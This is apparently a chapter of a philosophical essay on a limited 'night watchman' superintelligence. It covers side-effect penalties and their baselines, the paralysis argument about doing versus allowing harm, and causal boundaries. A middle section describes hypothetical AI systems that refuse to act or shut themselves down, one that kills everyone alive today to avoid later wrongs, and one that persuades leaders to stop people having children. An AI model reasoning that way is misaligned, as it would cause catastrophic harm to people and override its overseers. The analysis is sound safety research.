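AI researchers had met the same problem on a much smaller scale. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, looked for a way to make an agent finish its task without damaging things that the task does not mention. At each step the agent received

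reward − β × (deviation from the baseline),

where β sets how much side effects cost. Their measure of deviation asked how many situations the agent could reach from the baseline but could no longer reach, or could reach only more slowly, from where it was. Breaking a vase scores badly on this measure because nothing the agent does can put the vase back together.

Researchers have tried different baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent is rewarded for reaching a certain square and can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off.

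| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The room at the start | Takes the sushi away from the diner | Rescues the vase |
| The room as it would be if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| The room as it would be if the agent did nothing from this step on | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

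An agent that compared the world with its starting state obstructed a diner because eating sushi is irreversible. A watchman with that baseline would treat every lasting change as damage, so it might stop two countries from merging voluntarily. A watchman that compared the world with how it would have been without the watchman might save a city from an invading army and then have a reason to let the city burn, since it would have burned anyway.

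The third baseline avoided both failures, and Krakovna and her colleagues recommended it, but it leaves out the effects of the agent's earlier actions. In 2020 Krakovna discussed an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops and, if it leaves the door open, lets in wind that will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so it gives the agent no reason to close the door. We want this agent to undo the effects of its own act, though we didn't want that in the conveyor belt example. Nozick's principle of compensation likewise requires a protector to make up for what it has done to people. A watchman whose baseline was always the present moment would owe Lowland nothing, because by the time anyone complained, Lowland's weak position would be part of the baseline.

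These experiments were done before language models could act as agents, in rooms of only a few dozen squares. Alexander Turner and colleagues later tested a related penalty in a larger game, and in another 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The simplest version of that reward again gave the agent a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues removed that reason by counting only the tasks that would still have been possible under a default course of action, which again requires choosing a baseline. The small scale matters less than it might seem, because the obstruction followed from the agent's rule, and a more capable agent would only have followed that rule more effectively.

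### Doing harm and allowing it

Perhaps a watchman could avoid comparing whole worlds if it were responsible only for harm it does, not harm it merely allows. Side constraints rely on this distinction. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) tried to show that the distinction has absurd consequences for anyone whose acts affect the distant future.

"The Paralysis Argument", by William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, uses the example of a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds are likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, and everything that person and their descendants do happens partly because of the trip. Some of them will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened. Other accidents won't happen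 because the people who would have caused them were never born. Over the centuries the trip may cause and prevent thousands of deaths, and the driver has no reason to expect more of one than the other.

Most people who believe in moral constraints think the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm or the reason for giving an equal benefit. This explains why nobody may drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are about to drown. But the reason to do good isn't stronger when I'm the one who does it. If somebody else can save five people with the only vial of a drug, I should let them have it, even if I could save one person with it.

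Suppose killing someone counts as −6, letting someone die as −1, and either saving someone or letting them be saved as +1. Suppose also that each unforeseen effect is as likely to be a death as a rescue. Each effect then averages (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5 if a person goes out and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 if they stay at home. A thousand such effects from a trip total −2,500 on average, so the trip is wrong even if its purpose is to save a child, which adds only 1. It follows that people should do as little as possible. Even sealing themselves in a bomb shelter is ruled out, because they would first have to travel there and stock it.

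MacAskill and Mogensen offer this conclusion, which they do not believe, as a reason to give up part of the usual view of constraints. It would apply especially strongly to a watchman, since sending a million soldiers home a day early would probably change dozens of conceptions on that day alone.

An obvious reply is that nobody has to consider effects that no one could foresee. They answer with a button that gives you a small benefit but has a tiny chance of killing one person. Suppose the chance is just low enough to ignore. If you then learn that the button might kill a million people with the same probability, you should think again. So there is no fixed probability below which consequences stop mattering. Another reply is that other people's choices come between the trip and the deaths. But most of us think an arms dealer should not sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if the dictator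 would buy them from somebody else. The arms dealer case is a problem for Nozick's rule that nobody may forbid an act that leads to harm only through someone's later decision to do wrong. The rule would not cover most road deaths, though, because no one decides to cause them.

Unruh gave a better answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). If an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so the driver may go. D'Alessandro thinks this reply is correct.

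MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar defence using a case from Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients inside. Everyone in town may be safer overall, but the purchase still seems wrong. Someone who accepts Unruh's answer can say that the ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over and makes up for it with a different benefit, whereas the trip to the supermarket doesn't raise anyone's risk of any harm. This distinction seems reasonable, and it would rule out a watchman that made everyone safer on average by sometimes killing a bystander.

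But the exemption depends on ignorance. Suppose the watchman can stop an army only by destroying a bridge, and knows this will delay ambulances to a nearby clinic. It may even know which patients are likely to die. It cannot claim that its act is as likely to help them as to harm them. The better it predicts, the fewer of its acts it can defend in this way. It could probably never predict conceptions many years ahead, so it would not be completely paralysed, but many more acts would be forbidden to it than to a human police force.

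It is also unclear whether such a watchman could ever merely allow something to happen. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held, roughly, that a person makes something happen if most of the other ways he could have behaved would have prevented it. On this account, even sitting still can be doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of Henry, who lies motionless in a sealed room while electric dust settles and closes a circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Most people would say that Henry let Bill die. MacAskill and Mogensen add that a whole future may depend on someone's sitting still even though no single event in it does, because each event might also have happened under most of the alternatives.

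Almost anything a superintelligent watchman did would disturb millions of lives, so a particular car crash in 2090 would probably not happen under most of its alternatives to doing nothing. On Bennett's account, an agent makes something happen if it would not have happened under most of the agent's alternatives. If Bennett is right, the watchman makes the crash happen by doing nothing, and if it acted, it would be responsible for whatever crashes replaced that one. Neither course would then keep it out of people's lives, and the distinction between doing and allowing would give it no reason to prefer one.

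MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape this problem by aiming to improve the very long-term future, because only a benefit on that scale can compete with all the unforeseen harms. They admit that this is extremely demanding for a person. It would be worse for a night watchman, because a protector that justified everything it did by its effect on all future generations would no longer have a narrow task. It would have become the sovereign AI that the night watchman was supposed to replace.

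### When an AI takes the asymmetry seriously

D'Alessandro asks what an AI system would do if its developers trained it on these principles. It might refuse to act or shut itself down, but he points out that developers would probably replace such a system. They also couldn't solve the problem by telling the system never to risk serious harm, since that rule, like an infinite penalty for killing, would leave it unable to act. If they allowed risks below a certain level, the system would still need a way to choose between two acts above that level, such as one that would kill a thousand people and one that would kill everybody.

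He then describes two ways in which such a system could become dangerous. In the first, it applies the rule to its own future conduct. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, which would bring between 10²³ and 10³⁸ new people into existence, all of whom would suffer some harm. If it counts each of these harms as its own doing and aims to do as little wrong as possible over its whole existence, it might conclude that killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today is the lesser wrong. Several philosophers defend the principle behind this reasoning, that one has a duty to violate a few rights now to avoid violating more of them oneself later.

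In the second case, the system persuades people to stop having children without committing any violation. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

These are only possibilities, since they require a system that accepts a strong asymmetry between harms and benefits and ignores the reply D'Alessandro favours. A designer could block the first by applying each constraint to the system's current act, with no exception for preventing its own later wrongs. The second is much harder to block because a ban on force doesn't cover arguments, however persuasive.

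D'Alessandro thinks that a libertarian morality like Nozick's might avoid the conclusion about having children, because creating someone is not obviously a wrongful use of that person. But he worries that such a morality would also permit, for example, a hobbyist to engineer a deadly virus in a garage. Nozick's principle of risk would let a protector stop the hobbyist. It gives less justification for stopping a monopolist who buys up a scarce drug and charges more than patients can pay.

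### Boundaries as causal facts

Some researchers hoped to define interference without first settling which rights people have. Andrew Critch began writing about this in 2022, using the idea of a boundary. He defines a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions", either in physical space or in something more abstract, such as a computer network. Cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders are all boundaries in this sense.

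A Markov blanket makes the idea precise. It is a layer between an inside and an outside such that, once you know the state of the layer, knowing more about the outside tells you nothing further about the inside. Over time, this becomes a condition about prediction:

P(inside next | inside now, layer now, outside now) = P(inside next | inside now, layer now).

If a house has a strong lock and you know the state of its rooms, walls and doors tonight, you might put the chance of finding everything in place tomorrow at 99%, whether or not there is a burglar in the street. If the lock is weak, the chance might be 99% without a burglar and 60% with one. What is outside now changes the prediction even though you know the state of the house, so the boundary leaks. Critch measures leaks in both directions, as information that gets in or out without passing properly through the boundary.

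Counting only bodily intrusions as interference could spare a watchman much of the paralysis argument. Sending soldiers home early may delay drivers without touching their bodies, so it crosses nobody's boundary, even if a resulting chain of births leads to a fatal crash a century later. But a definition that ignored long causal chains would also excuse a watchman that killed through one. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing a very complicated machine that will kill someone in the front row of a theatre if you press a button. If you press it, you have killed that person, however many steps the machine takes.

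The measure also does not distinguish a burglar from a guest with a key, since both change the inside of the house. Distinguishing them requires some account of permission.

Dalrymple's contrast between pandemics, which a watchman guarding boundaries could prevent, and cancer, which grows inside a person's boundary, is less clear than it looks. A virus comes from outside, so a watchman could destroy it in the air or in a terrorist's laboratory without crossing anyone's skin. Once it has infected somebody, treating the patient crosses the same boundary as removing a tumour, and vaccinating people against their will crosses it before they are ill. Some cancers also begin outside, in the smoke from a neighbour's factory, and the watchman could act against the factory but not against the tumour it had caused.

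Under the causal definition, there are far more boundaries than any protector could defend. A surgeon who removes a tumour destroys millions of cells, each with a membrane. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, the critic of Dalrymple's hypothesis thought that people could define boundaries mathematically and that different scientific theories would mostly agree on where they lie. He objected that people, animals, organisations and communities all have boundaries, and that these conflict. Even if mathematics can locate the boundary of a cell, a family or a country, somebody still has to decide which ones the watchman should protect.

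Speech raises a further problem, because lies and truths both reach the brain through the eyes and ears, which are the proper channels. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagined a superintelligence controlled by China or the United States trying to disrupt the other country's culture. He thought a watchman could prevent this, but that the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is more ambiguous than the other limits it would enforce. He also thought a slightly wrong answer might become permanent. The same worry applies to a system that persuades people not to have children.

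The definitions also disagree about surveillance, which any watchman would need. Reading someone's messages doesn't prevent them from doing anything, so on Steiner's definition they are as free as before. On Critch's, the answer depends on whether their boundary stops at their skin or includes their phone. For Nozick, it depends on whether the list of rights includes a right to keep messages private. If it does, the watchman needs a justification for reading innocent people's messages, and it couldn't know who was innocent without reading them first.
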